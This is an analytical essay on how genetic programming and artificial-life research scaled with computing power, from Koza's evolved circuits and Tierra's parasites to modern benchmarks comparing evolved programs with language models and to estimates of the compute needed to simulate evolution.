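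Koza, Bennett and colleagues used the method to design eight different circuits, not only filters, and got a satisfactory design on the first or second run of each. Koza emphasizes how little engineering knowledge the group put into the representation. For circuits, that knowledge consisted of components and ways to connect them, and for lenses, of the table of surfaces and materials that optical designers already use. The simulators, however, contained a great deal of physics and, for most of the results, used most of the computer time. Koza expects the method to do well under conditions that include having a good simulator, and many problems in AI have nothing comparable.

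### Results that compete with people

Lang's comparison had been between two algorithms. Koza's group increasingly compared its results with the work of human engineers and scientists, and called a result human-competitive if it met any one of eight criteria. In brief, the result:

- matches or improves on a patented invention, or could be patented now;
- equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new science;
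- equals or beats an entry in an archive that recognized experts maintain;
- is publishable as new science, however it came about;
- equals or beats the latest in a series of improving human solutions to a long-standing problem;
- equals or beats something that counted as an achievement when someone first discovered it;
- solves a problem of indisputable difficulty; or
- holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs they wrote.

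The criteria are public and refer to standards outside the field, which makes them better than an inventor's own opinion, but some are much harder to meet than others. Koza's list includes a rule for cellular automata (grids of simple interacting cells) that beat every rule people had written for a well-studied task. It also includes a team of simulated soccer players that finished in the middle of the rankings against 34 human-written teams. Koza's company, Genetic Programming Inc., counted 36 human-competitive results on a web page last updated in 2007. The 76 results on Koza's 2010 list came from many research groups.

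Most of the designs that matched patents were not copies. Koza's group tried to reproduce the functions of six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 and, separately, of six patented lens systems. Only one design in each set infringed the original patent. The rest either used the inventor's principle in a different structure or solved the problem in another way. Koza's explanation is that a specification usually has many solutions and the search is not biased toward the one a person happened to find.

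Matching the patents is good evidence that genetic programming could produce real designs. It does not settle the dispute with Lang, because a hill climber with the same components and simulator might have matched them too, perhaps with less computation.

The idea of human-competitive results also led to an annual prize, the Human-Competitive Awards or "Humies", presented at the field's main conference. Koza's 2010 list has a column showing which results won one. A prize like this encourages researchers to report their best results but gives them no reason to report how many attempts failed.

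### Private money and ordinary computers

Genetic Programming Inc. operated the two largest machines. In an August 1999 announcement, *1000-Pentium beowulf computer for genetic programming research*, Koza described the company as "a privately funded research group" without naming the source of the money. Much of it probably came from Koza. According to LittleSis' *John Koza*, he co-founded Scientific Games, ran it from 1973 to 1987, and co-invented the rub-off instant lottery ticket there. He then taught at Stanford University as a consulting professor until 2003. With private money, the group could use a month of machine time on one problem without persuading a grant committee. No outside funder could insist on a comparison with hill climbing using the same amount of computation.

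The 1,000-processor machine was built for genetic programming from ordinary parts, using 500 desktop computers without disks or screens and two 25-ton air conditioners to cool them. Each processor could hold its own population of 10,000 programs, so the machine could hold ten million. In every generation, each processor sent about 2% of its programs to each of four neighbors. If scoring a program took a tenth of a second, a generation took about 17 minutes, and the machine could complete about 86 a day.

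Communication used less than 1% of the processors' time, so doubling the number of processors would have nearly doubled the number of candidates the group could test. Many programs of the time gained much less from extra processors, so it was natural to expect genetic programming to benefit from Moore's law.

Much of the work needed only small machines. In 1999 Bennett, Koza and colleagues reported in *Building a Parallel Computer System for $18,000 that Performs a Half Peta-Flop* that a cluster of ten processors could solve 14 problems on which genetic programming had already matched people, each within a couple of days. A shortage of hardware therefore did not keep other groups from trying the method on problems of that difficulty.

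### Five computers and 28 results

Koza measured the group's computers in petacycles per day, where a petacycle is 10¹⁵ ticks of a processor's clock.

| Computer | Period | Petacycles per day | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments Lisp machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 1 | 0 |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 204 | 12 |
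| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 30 | 13,900 | 12 |

Koza points out that the slower early machines produced few results or none, while the faster ones produced many. That is true of the table as a whole, but nearly all of the increase came by the third machine, the Parsytec, which produced 12 results. The Alpha cluster was seven times as fast as the Parsytec and produced two. The Pentium cluster could do about 68 times as much computing per day as the Parsytec and also produced 12.

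The newer Pentium cluster looks better when results are counted per year, because its period was shorter. If the periods are taken as five years and two years, the group produced 2.4 results a year on the Parsytec and six a year on the Pentium cluster. But if both machines had run without a break, each result on the Pentium cluster would have used about 27 times as much computing.

The counts are uncertain. Genetic Programming Inc.'s website attributed 15 of the 36 results it listed to the 1995 machine, five to the Alpha cluster and one to the 1994 machine, while Koza's later table gives 12, two and two. The website's figures leave at most 15 for the Pentium cluster. By either count, the Pentium cluster, the group's largest machine, produced no more results than the 1995 machine, which had less than a sixtieth of its power.

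Koza did not take this as a sign of diminishing returns, because he thought the group was solving harder problems. The group solved toy problems on the Lisp machine. On the Transtech, it got results that matched human work but did not involve patents, and on the Parsytec it began to reproduce patented inventions from the 20th century. It reproduced six more from the 21st century on the Pentium cluster. A single run of 28.8 days, about eight times the group's average, then produced two patentable inventions. Koza counted the extra length of that run as another tenfold increase in computing.

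The two inventions are the best evidence for this view because the group was no longer reproducing something it already knew to be possible. Both concern controllers, devices that keep a machine or process at a target, as a thermostat does with temperature. The most common type, PID, responds to the size of the current error, how much error has built up and how fast it is changing. Engineers use published rules to set the weight of each. Genetic programming found rules that worked better than two standard sets, and three controllers of other types that outperformed a PID controller tuned by the standard rules. Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter received a US patent on the work in 2005.

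### The forecast

In a 2000 abstract, listed in Genetic Programming Inc.'s *John R. Koza—List Of Publications—2000*, Koza's group wrote that genetic programming was "on the threshold of routinely producing human-competitive results". By 2003, a new book by the group claimed that the method "now routinely delivers" them. Computerwoche's *software that learns by doing*, a press report published after the controller patent, quotes Koza as saying that the group had a million times more computer power than in the late 1980s.

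Koza's 2010 forecast started from the six circuits that matched 21st-century patents. Each had taken a run of about 80 hours, or 100 petacycles. If computing capacity kept doubling every 18 months, Koza wrote, the same run would take about 48 minutes in a decade and "about 48 seconds" in two. (The last figure should be about 29 seconds, since Koza gives the time as 0.01% of the original.) He therefore expected people to use genetic programming increasingly "to automatically generate ever-more complex human-competitive results".

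The forecast was narrower than the premise of the 1992 book, which had covered virtually every problem in AI. By 2010 Koza was describing the kinds of problem on which evolutionary methods might be especially productive, including those where the shape of the solution is unknown, those where an approximate answer will do, and those where people can state the goal clearly but have no idea how to write the program.

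### Why counting successes does not give a scaling curve

Koza could forecast running times from Moore's law alone. To forecast complexity, he also needed to know how the difficulty of the problems that genetic programming could solve depended on the amount of computing, and his tables do not show this.

The table lists no failures, so twelve successes in 15 attempts would look the same as twelve in 150. The group also chose its own problems and could pick harder ones whenever it had a faster machine, which makes the flat count hard to interpret. It might hide great progress, as Koza believed, but it might equally reflect how many projects a small team could complete and write up in a few years.

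Koza's stages don't measure difficulty either. A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious, and has no reason to consider how many evaluations a computer would need to find it. A circuit from 2001 may be harder to evolve than Campbell's filter, but the patent date doesn't show by how much.

The amount of computing is easier to estimate. The $18,000 cluster could do roughly half a petacycle a day and its runs lasted a couple of days, so the 14 older problems needed about one petacycle each at most. The 21st-century circuits took about 100, and the run that gave the patentable inventions took about 860. These figures partly support Koza's claim that the later results were harder. But typical runs on the large cluster were not much longer, at three or four days, so the group may have used whatever machine it had for as long as was convenient. The figures therefore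 don't show how much computing the later problems required.

Koza's group was also changing its methods while its hardware got faster. During the 1990s it added ways to reuse parts of a circuit, and later it evolved designs whose component values were formulas instead of fixed numbers. Daida and colleagues had shown that one unreported setting could change the number of successful runs by a factor of 73, slightly more than the difference in speed between the Parsytec and the Pentium cluster. Koza would have had to hold the software constant to attribute the results to the hardware.

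Koza's group could have produced a scaling curve for circuits by taking one family of filters with increasingly strict specifications, running the same program many times on each specification, and recording the computing needed for a 90% chance of success. Running a hill climber on the same filters would also have addressed Lang's objection.

The forecast depends heavily on how the computing needed grows with the number of parts in a circuit. Two decades of Moore's law would give about 10,000 times as much computing. Campbell's ladder had 14 parts, a capacitor and an inductor on each of seven rungs. If the computing needed grew with the square of the number of parts, 10,000 times as much would be enough for a circuit with 1,400 parts. If each additional part doubled the computing needed, it would be enough for 27 parts, and Koza's tables are compatible with either pattern of growth.

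## Evolving software after the computing power arrived

*Jaws 30* (Langdon, 2023) estimates that genetic programming had about a million times as much computing power 30 years after Koza's first book, assuming a doubling every 18 months. Langdon, a longtime researcher in the field, also asked "Are we evolving small things?" in the paper, which celebrated the book's anniversary.

Yampolskiy had in effect answered yes in 2018, when he found no software evolved from scratch that would take a programmer an hour to write. Under his rules, an evolved program could call existing libraries but could not start from an earlier version of itself.

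Yampolskiy's main example was AI Programmer, a 2017 system that its creators said could generate complete programs. It needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that prints "hi", and the code ended in random characters with unmatched brackets. A program that prints "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations. Yampolskiy acknowledged that this was an extreme case, but he also cited a 2009 literature review by John Woodward and Ruibin Bai, who found no evolved program with more than two nested loops.

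Yampolskiy compared the field's progress to what random search would achieve with more computing, which is too harsh even for AI Programmer. Guessing a particular string of 17 letters and spaces at random would take around 10²⁴ attempts, so the system's scores must have helped guide its search. Still, a target only 8.5 times as long as "hi" took more than 1,000 times as many generations.

Yampolskiy considered a shortage of computing as an explanation. By one estimate he quotes, simulating the nervous systems of a billion years of animal evolution within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the best supercomputers of 2018 managed about 10¹⁷. But this gap shows only that copying nature in full is infeasible. He also notes that, until 2010, people could have asked why artificial neural networks performed so much worse than natural ones, and that more data and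 computing turned out to be a large part of the answer.

He concluded that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, so evolution has no smooth path to follow. Discreteness can't be the whole explanation, because Koza's filter was also discrete but could improve one rung at a time. Programs often lack such intermediate steps.

### How the work grows

In *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, Stimpson (2011) measured how much harder it is to evolve a program that needs more statements. The task was always to sort a list of numbers. A person can write a simple sorting program in three statements in one language, but needs twelve in another, lower-level language.

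| | Three-statement version | Twelve-statement version |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs that work | 1 in 760 | 1 in 31 million |
| Median generations to evolve one | 242 | 34,934 |
| Programs scored, at 20 per generation | 4,840 | About 700,000 |

Evolution was slower than drawing programs at random on the easy version but dozens of times faster on the hard one, so selection was helping. When Stimpson varied the number of variables, the search took only about ten times as long when working programs were 100 times rarer. But if every extra statement makes working programs several times rarer, the search time still grows exponentially. Stimpson used one main task and very small populations, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

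The growth in work also depends on how a program's parts interact. *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* (Ondas, Pelikan and Sastry, 2005) used two artificial problems. In the first, each correct part earned a point regardless of the others, and the work grew as a low-order polynomial as the number of parts rose from 5 to 100. In the second, parts were scored in groups, and a group's score fell as it gained correct parts, until all were correct. For example, a group of four would score 0.75 with no correct parts, 0 with three and 1 with all four. On this problem the work appeared to grow exponentially, even with no more than 33 parts.

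Ondas and colleagues designed the second problem to defeat the method, and they used crossover without mutation. The problem is a worst case, but real programs can have similar traps. In a third language that Stimpson tried, a loop took five statements, while a single "compare and swap" statement slightly improved the list's order. Stimpson suspected that evolution was breaking nearly finished loops to insert another swap, because the extra swap raised the score.

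### Fragile code, bloat and lost information

One wrong character can stop a program from running. Woodward and Bai argued that code is less robust than DNA, and that crossover moves pieces of code out of the context that gave them meaning. For instance, an instruction that uses a loop's counter is of little use outside the loop.

Langdon disputes the idea that software is fragile. A system can limit itself to changes that obey the language's grammar, and he cites a growing body of work in which altered programs often still run and produce an answer. This removes the objection about fragility, but a change that is harmless because it has no effect on the output gives selection no basis for favoring it, even if it was a step forward.

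Such invisible changes are more common in deep programs. In the operation *x* OR *y*, for example, the result is 1 whenever *x* is 1, so a change in *y* has no effect. If each operation on the way to the output hides a change half the time, a change ten levels down will show up in only about one test in 1,000. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes large evolved trees in which the output of some branches no longer depends on their inputs. Langdon proposes building large programs from many shallow trees, each with good connections to the outside, so that tests can detect most changes.

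Evolved programs also tend to bloat, which means that they grow without a matching improvement in performance. Bloat makes every evaluation more expensive, so a faster computer may spend much of its extra power running useless code. Langdon counts 426 entries on the problem in the genetic programming bibliography. The usual remedy is a limit on size or depth, though this can also interfere with the search. (He points out that human programmers write bloated code too.)

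### The programming benchmarks

Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector gave researchers a common set of 29 textbook programming problems in 2015. Helmuth and Peter Kelly added 25 harder ones, called PSB2, in 2021. In one, the program must reverse every word of five or more letters in a sentence. Most of these exercises would take an experienced programmer well under an hour, so even a perfect score would not meet Yampolskiy's challenge.

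By 2021, evolutionary methods had solved most of the first set. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) reviewed 54 papers and found only three problems with no reported success. The standard for success was generous, since researchers usually made 100 runs on each problem and counted it as solved if even one succeeded.

Some of the progress came from a better way to use test results. Lexicase selection chooses parents by their performance on individual tests instead of their total score, so a program that handles one difficult case can survive even if it fails elsewhere. It solved 13 of the 25 newer problems. A version that runs only a sample of the tests in each generation, which leaves computing time for more generations, solved 17. *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023) tried choosing the sample more carefully, which greatly improved the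 results on some problems and made them worse on another.

*Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2021) compared published results from genetic programming with those of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant based on a language model. The best types of genetic programming had each solved 25 of the 29 older problems, and Copilot solved 24. On the newer problems, genetic programming solved 17 and Copilot 15. Judging by these counts alone, a forecaster in 2021 would have rated the two methods about equal.

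The practical differences were much larger. Copilot took seconds and worked from a description in English. Genetic programming could take days, usually needed 100 or more worked examples, and often produced code that was hard to read. Copilot's training data probably included some of the exercises, but memorization did not fully explain its results. When Sobania and colleagues changed several details of a checksum exercise, Copilot changed its code to match.

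*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) makes a more even comparison between PushGP, a leading genetic programming system, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. Each made 100 attempts at every PSB2 task, with up to 200 examples.

| Method | Information provided | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved in over half of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushGP | Examples | 17 | 5 |
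| GPT-4o | Examples | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Description | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | Both | 18 | 14 |

Given only examples, GPT-4o and PushGP performed about equally well. GPT-4o became far more reliable when it also had a description of the task, which PushGP cannot use. PushGP solved five tasks that GPT-4o never solved, but it solved four of those in at most three of 100 runs. Together they solved 23 of the 25 tasks.

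One PushGP attempt scored about 1.2 million programs, while GPT-4o wrote one. But GPT-4o had already gone through enormously expensive training, and Hernandez and colleagues say a fair comparison would give genetic programming equivalent computing. Nobody has run that test on these tasks. The trend still favored language models. A later version of the Copilot study raised its count from 15 to 20, while PushGP's count was 17 in both 2021 and 2025, and language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o.

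Genetic programming also competes with symbolic tools, which construct programs by logical search, when people can state exactly what a program must do. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared such tools with GPT-5 in four areas where this is possible. The tools beat or roughly matched GPT-5, which had one attempt per problem, and ran faster even on weaker hardware.

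In *Narcissus* (2026), better guidance for the search made a much bigger difference than the choice between evolution and systematic search. The test used 587 small bit-manipulation problems, with five minutes for each. Trying programs in order solved 300, while genetic search with fixed guidance solved about 57. With guidance from a language model that took account of the surrounding code, genetic search solved 349 and systematic search solved 350. In a harder setting, where the search could not split a problem into cases, genetic search was slightly ahead, with 33 problems against 26.

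### Populations of a billion

Genetic programming was slow to benefit from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that made large neural networks practical. A GPU works best when many of its units carry out the same instruction, but every program in a population is different. Researchers had largely solved this problem by 2026.

In *Galop*, Hill Roy and Kelly (2026) evolved 2.15 billion programs for 100 generations on a single GPU in a little over two hours. That is about 200 times as many programs as Koza's 1,000-processor machine could hold. The GPU programs were very simple, with at most 50 instructions and no loops, and the task was to recover a short formula from 64 data points.

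Hill Roy and Kelly leave open whether populations of this size improve the search. In their smaller runs on one formula, raising the population from 10,000 to 100,000 increased the share of successful runs from 28% to 44%. This is a real improvement for roughly ten times as many evaluations, but two population sizes on one problem are too few to predict what a billion programs would do.

Haut, Basin and colleagues (2026) varied the population size over a much wider range in *The Effects of Population Size on the Performance of BEAGLE*. They tried to recover seven physics formulas, making 30 runs of 15 minutes on each.

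| Population | Successful runs out of 210 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 93 |
| 10,000 | 74 |
| 100,000 | 69 |
| 1 million | 82 |
| 5 million | 102 |
| 10 million | 112 |
| 100 million | 17 |

Since the time was fixed, larger populations ran for fewer generations. The largest completed only six to nine, which probably explains its collapse. Most of the other settings scored about 600 million programs per run, so the experiment shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between population size and generations. The best division differed by problem. One formula needed a population of millions to be solved consistently, while another did best with 1,000 programs and many generations. To measure the effect of more computing, Haut and colleagues would have to repeat the runs with 150 minutes and then 1,500.

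Two modern systems, BEAGLE and the PushGP system in the 2025 comparison, relied on selection and mutation. Neither used crossover, the operation that Holland and Koza considered central.

### Formulas, repairs and improvements

Recovering a formula from data, known as symbolic regression, remains one of genetic programming's main uses, as *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes. The task suits the method well because a slightly wrong formula usually gets only a slightly worse score, an approximate answer may be good enough, and users generally want a short formula.

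Evolution has also become useful for software by modifying existing programs instead of creating new ones from scratch. Automated program repair starts with a mostly working program written by people and searches for a change that fixes a bug. Stephanie Forrest, Claire Le Goues and colleagues showed in 2009 that genetic programming could do this. Genetic improvement applies the same idea to making programs faster, reducing their memory or energy use, or moving them to new hardware. Langdon cites reports on such work at Facebook and Bloomberg.

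These uses avoid several obstacles to evolving new software. A useful change may be only a few lines, the existing code supplies working parts, and its tests can reveal whether a change has broken anything. Yampolskiy's definition excludes programs that start from an existing version, so these uses do not contradict him, but they do show that his test would miss much of the method's practical value.

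### What became of Koza's forecast

Koza's safest prediction was that runs would get faster. If computing power doubled every 18 months from 2010 to 2026, it would grow about 1,600-fold and cut an 80-hour run to three minutes. Galop's programs are too simple compared with Koza's circuits to test that figure, but its populations leave little doubt that the same search could now run far faster.

He also expected wider use, and the evidence supports this. The field's bibliography grew from about 10,000 entries in the mid-2010s to 16,367 in 2023, and companies tried evolutionary repair on their own code. Publication counts are a weak measure of success, but these trials suggest the growth was not only academic.

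The prediction that results would grow ever more complex failed for software written from scratch. After decades of faster hardware, leading systems were still unreliable on short programming exercises. The evidence is less clear for circuits and other physical designs, because the software benchmarks do not test them. Langdon mentions new quantum circuits as an encouraging example and says many winners of the field's annual prize used genetic programming.

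A forecaster in 2010 had some reason to treat software and circuits differently. In 2005, Ondas and colleagues had shown that the work required could grow slowly when parts received credit separately and exponentially when they did not. Koza's filter was closer to the first case, while a program that needs several loops working together before it passes any test is closer to the second.

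## Artificial life and the search for open-ended evolution

Genetic programming stalls when no test rewards the next step, and a person has to write the tests. Researchers in artificial life hoped to do without tests. Their programs would survive by copying themselves, as organisms do, and competition with other programs would provide the challenge. Christopher Langton named the field at a 1987 workshop in Los Alamos, New Mexico. According to *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), Langton wanted researchers to study life "as it could be" as well as life as it is.

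In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray set out to start from a single self-copying program and obtain "increasing diversity and complexity in a parallel to the Cambrian explosion", the burst of new animal forms that he dated to 600 million years ago. In a genetic algorithm, the programmer decides in advance what counts as success, and Ray thought such systems led to a dead end. When programs copy themselves, each new kind of program changes what the others need to do to survive, so the challenge can keep growing.

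Ray also noted that instruction sets like the one in the experiment can express any computation, and inferred that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity. That doesn't follow, because a language may be able to express a program that no chain of surviving changes leads to.

### How Tierra works

Ray's system, Tierra, is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, and placed it in the soup. It does only one thing:

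1. It searches for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts the two addresses to find its length.
2. It asks for a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It releases the copy, which gets its own simulated processor, and goes back to step 2.

Tierra gives each program a short turn on the processor. When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that have made the most errors. Programs therefore compete for memory and processor time. Variation comes from random bit flips in memory and from copying errors, which flip one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, a program of 80 instructions makes a faulty copy once in every 12 to 31 attempts.

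Almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code. Ray reduced the problem by using only 32 instructions and replacing numerical addresses with patterns. A jump followed by the pattern 0001, for example, goes to the nearest place in memory that contains 1110. A program cannot overwrite another program's memory, but it can run the code there.

### Parasites, then a plateau

The first parasites came from a single flipped bit. The ancestor's copying routine starts with the pattern 1100, and the flip changes this to 1110, which also marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those. Its offspring have no copying routine, but when they search for 1100 they often find it in a neighbor and run the neighbor's code. They are shorter than their hosts, so they can reproduce faster. When hosts become scarce, most parasites fail to find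 a copying routine and die, and the hosts recover.

Hosts of 79 instructions that resisted these parasites then evolved, as did a parasite of 51 instructions that got around the resistance. Other programs exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran their copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy the host from then on. Ray had not programmed any of these relationships. The University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger, reported in 1992 that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

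In longer runs, the changes became less interesting. When Tierra treated large and small programs equally, program lengths stayed near 80 for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, depending on the run. They then jumped to between 400 and 800, and Ray never saw them settle in a substantially different range. The longest run was 2.86 billion instructions, which would have taken about two days on the faster computers Ray used.

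The number of different program lengths kept rising, from 366 in a run of 526 million instructions to 1,180 in a run of 2.56 billion. A forecaster who counted these lengths would have seen steady progress. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish tried to measure complexity instead, by counting only the instructions that affect a program's behavior. For example, an 80-instruction program has a complexity of 70 if any of the 32 available instructions would work equally well at ten of its positions.

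Standish analyzed a run of six billion instructions and sorted the programs into 26 kinds by how they interacted with one another. Seventeen of the kinds appeared in the first 402 million instructions, or 7% of the run, and only nine in the rest. The ancestor was the most complex, with a complexity of about 70. The nine late kinds had complexities between 26 and 44. One of them was 397 instructions long, but most of the added length was padding.

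Standish cautioned that the run was not especially long and that complexity might take much longer to build up. The usual explanation, however, was that the programs had quickly exhausted the possibilities of a simple environment. Ray's next project spread Tierra across the internet to give the programs a richer environment. By Standish's account, the project kept multicellular programs from reverting to single cells but did not produce growing complexity.

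### Sims's virtual creatures

Karl Sims took nearly the opposite approach in 1994, keeping the fitness function but enlarging the space of designs. Each genome described a body made of jointed blocks, together with a network of sensors, simple calculating units and muscles. One description of a leg could produce several legs, each with its own controls. A physics simulator ran each creature for perhaps ten seconds and scored it on a task such as swimming. The evolved creatures looked a lot like animals, though Sims had designed neither their bodies nor their movements. Some scored well by exploiting errors in the simulated physics.

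Sims explains in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* that the published video combines many independent simulations, which selected for swimming, walking, jumping, following or competing for a green cube, and which ran on a Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel supercomputer. The variety in the video can therefore give a misleading impression of what one run could do. Much of the novelty came from Sims choosing a new goal and starting again. Later researchers found that populations of virtual creatures tend to converge on a single design.

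### Avida and the nine functions

Avida, a descendant of Tierra, combines self-copying programs with rewards that researchers choose. *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, published in 2003 by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, used it to study how a complicated ability can evolve. The ancestral program had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. A program that read two 32-bit strings and output the correct result of any of nine logical functions earned extra energy, which let it run faster.

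The hardest function was EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever the two strings have the same bit and a 0 elsewhere. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 when both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. The rewards ranged from a factor of 2 for the easiest functions to 32 for EQU, and they multiplied, so a program that performed all nine functions would gain energy about 34 million (2²⁵) times as fast as one that performed none.

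| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

EQU evolved only when some simpler functions were rewarded, though no particular one was necessary. In one population that the researchers traced in detail, EQU appeared after 111 steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. Evolution can therefore cross a small gap in the rewards, but it failed to produce EQU when no simpler functions were rewarded.

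This is the same lesson as Koza's filters and the programming benchmarks, but from an experiment with much better controls. It also shows the limits of Avida as a route to open-ended evolution. Once a program can perform all nine functions, it can increase its fitness only by copying itself more efficiently, unless someone adds another function to reward.

### Measuring open-endedness

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard began developing a general test in 1992. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard attach a counter to each component of a system, such as a genotype (one exact version of a program's genome). The counter goes up by one for every time step the component exists. Suppose genotype A has lasted 100 steps, B 40 and C 10. The diversity is 3, the total activity is 150 and the mean is 50. If A dies out, its count is removed and the total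 drops to 50. A rising total does not by itself show novelty, because a fixed set of genotypes adds to it at every step just by surviving. Bedau and colleagues therefore also track diversity and "new activity", which comes from genotypes that have only just lasted long enough to suggest they are well adapted.

Some genotypes persist by luck, so Bedau and colleagues also run a "neutral shadow", a second population in which a randomly chosen member reproduces or dies whenever something is born or dies in the real system. Activity in the real system counts as adaptive only if it exceeds the shadow's. Bedau and colleagues then sort systems by whether their adaptive activity is absent, bounded, or growing without limit.

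Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, John Holland's model in which agents fight, trade and mate, and to the fossil record of the past 570 million years. Echo's adaptive activity was absent or bounded at every setting they tried. The fossil record, which covered up to 7,111 families of organisms, showed unbounded growth. They suspected that no existing artificial system would show such growth, and ranked building one that did "among the very highest priorities" of their field.

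The comparison was somewhat uneven. Bedau and colleagues used no shadow for the fossil record, because they took a family's presence in it as evidence of adaptive success. Recent rocks also contain more fossils, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. Under their formal definition, diversity is unbounded only if it keeps growing at least in proportion to time, so slower growth would count as bounded even if it never stopped. No finite run can prove whether diversity is bounded or unbounded in this sense.

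Channon reported in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* that Geb, a simulated world of interacting agents, was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test. Channon then looked for faults in the test and corrected those found in how it used the shadow. Geb passed the revised version as well. These results make it hard to maintain that artificial evolution always levels off by these statistics, but they also raise doubts about how much the statistics measure, since Geb clearly falls short of a biosphere.

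de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, show how much the shadow matters. They ran a simulation of predators and prey 20 times, for two million steps each, and used trait values such as "speed = 3" as the components. Total activity appeared to grow without limit in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in eight. After they subtracted the shadow, none of the 20 passed, and new adaptive activity was almost always zero. They judged the curves by eye, and they note that counting individuals or species might give a different answer. They add that no artificial system seems to have matched the open-endedness of life on Earth.

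### Who paid

Much of the early work was cheap. Ray developed most of Tierra's software on a Toshiba laptop, and the Santa Fe Institute, a private research center in New Mexico, published the results in its book series. The institute also gave Bedau and colleagues money and computing time, though their acknowledgments don't state how much money. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) credits the US National Science Foundation, also without stating an amount.

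The foundation later made a much larger commitment. Its BEACON center, which opened at Michigan State University in 2010 to study evolution in both organisms and computers, received about $5 million a year for a decade. (In Japan, a laboratory near Kyoto had already backed a plan to evolve an artificial brain.)

Tierra's plateau appeared within days on ordinary computers, so a lack of money does not readily explain it. A lack of money may help explain why measurements were so rare. Standish's complexity estimates for a single run took nearly eight years of processor time, run on many processors over about three months, and depended on computing grants from two Australian centers.

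### Was evolution only short of computing?

Defenders of artificial evolution can reply that nature had far more time. By Ray's dates, about three billion years separated the first known cells from the Cambrian explosion. Someone watching Earth for most of that period might also have concluded that evolution had levelled off. A plateau after two days, or even two years, is therefore weak evidence about what a much longer run would do.

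Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much longer, counting only the work of simulating nervous systems. They start with 10¹⁹ insects and give each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴ neurons. Adding other animals brings the total to about 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life:

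10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second, for a whole year

Detailed models of neurons would raise this to about 10⁴⁴. Models that treat groups of neurons as units could lower it by a factor of up to 1,000, to 10³⁴. (Shulman and Bostrom give the low end as 10³¹, which is 1,000 times less than their own inputs imply.)

When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer was Japan's K computer, which managed 10¹⁶ operations per second. It was too slow by a factor of 10²¹. They estimated that ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster, and at that rate the gap would take about 140 years to close. The fastest scientific supercomputers now exceed 10¹⁸ operations per second, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 10¹⁹.

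However, engineers would not need to reproduce the inefficiencies of natural selection. Much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to disease, and mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. A designer could select directly for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say the efficiency gain could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows, and the answer depends almost entirely on the size of that gain.

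| Saving over nature | Operations per second needed for one year | Time on the K computer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10³⁷ | 10²¹ years |
| 10⁵ | 10³² | 10¹⁶ years |
| 10¹⁰ | 10²⁷ | 10¹¹ years |
| 10²⁵ | 10¹² | 53 minutes |

The estimate may be too low because it leaves out simulating bodies and their surroundings, although a simple artificial environment might be enough. Evolution may also have been lucky to produce intelligence on Earth. Intelligent observers will always find that it did so on their own planet, even if it fails on nearly all others, so a faithful simulation might have to include many planets. Shulman and Bostrom still think the evolutionary record makes human-level AI somewhat more likely to be feasible.

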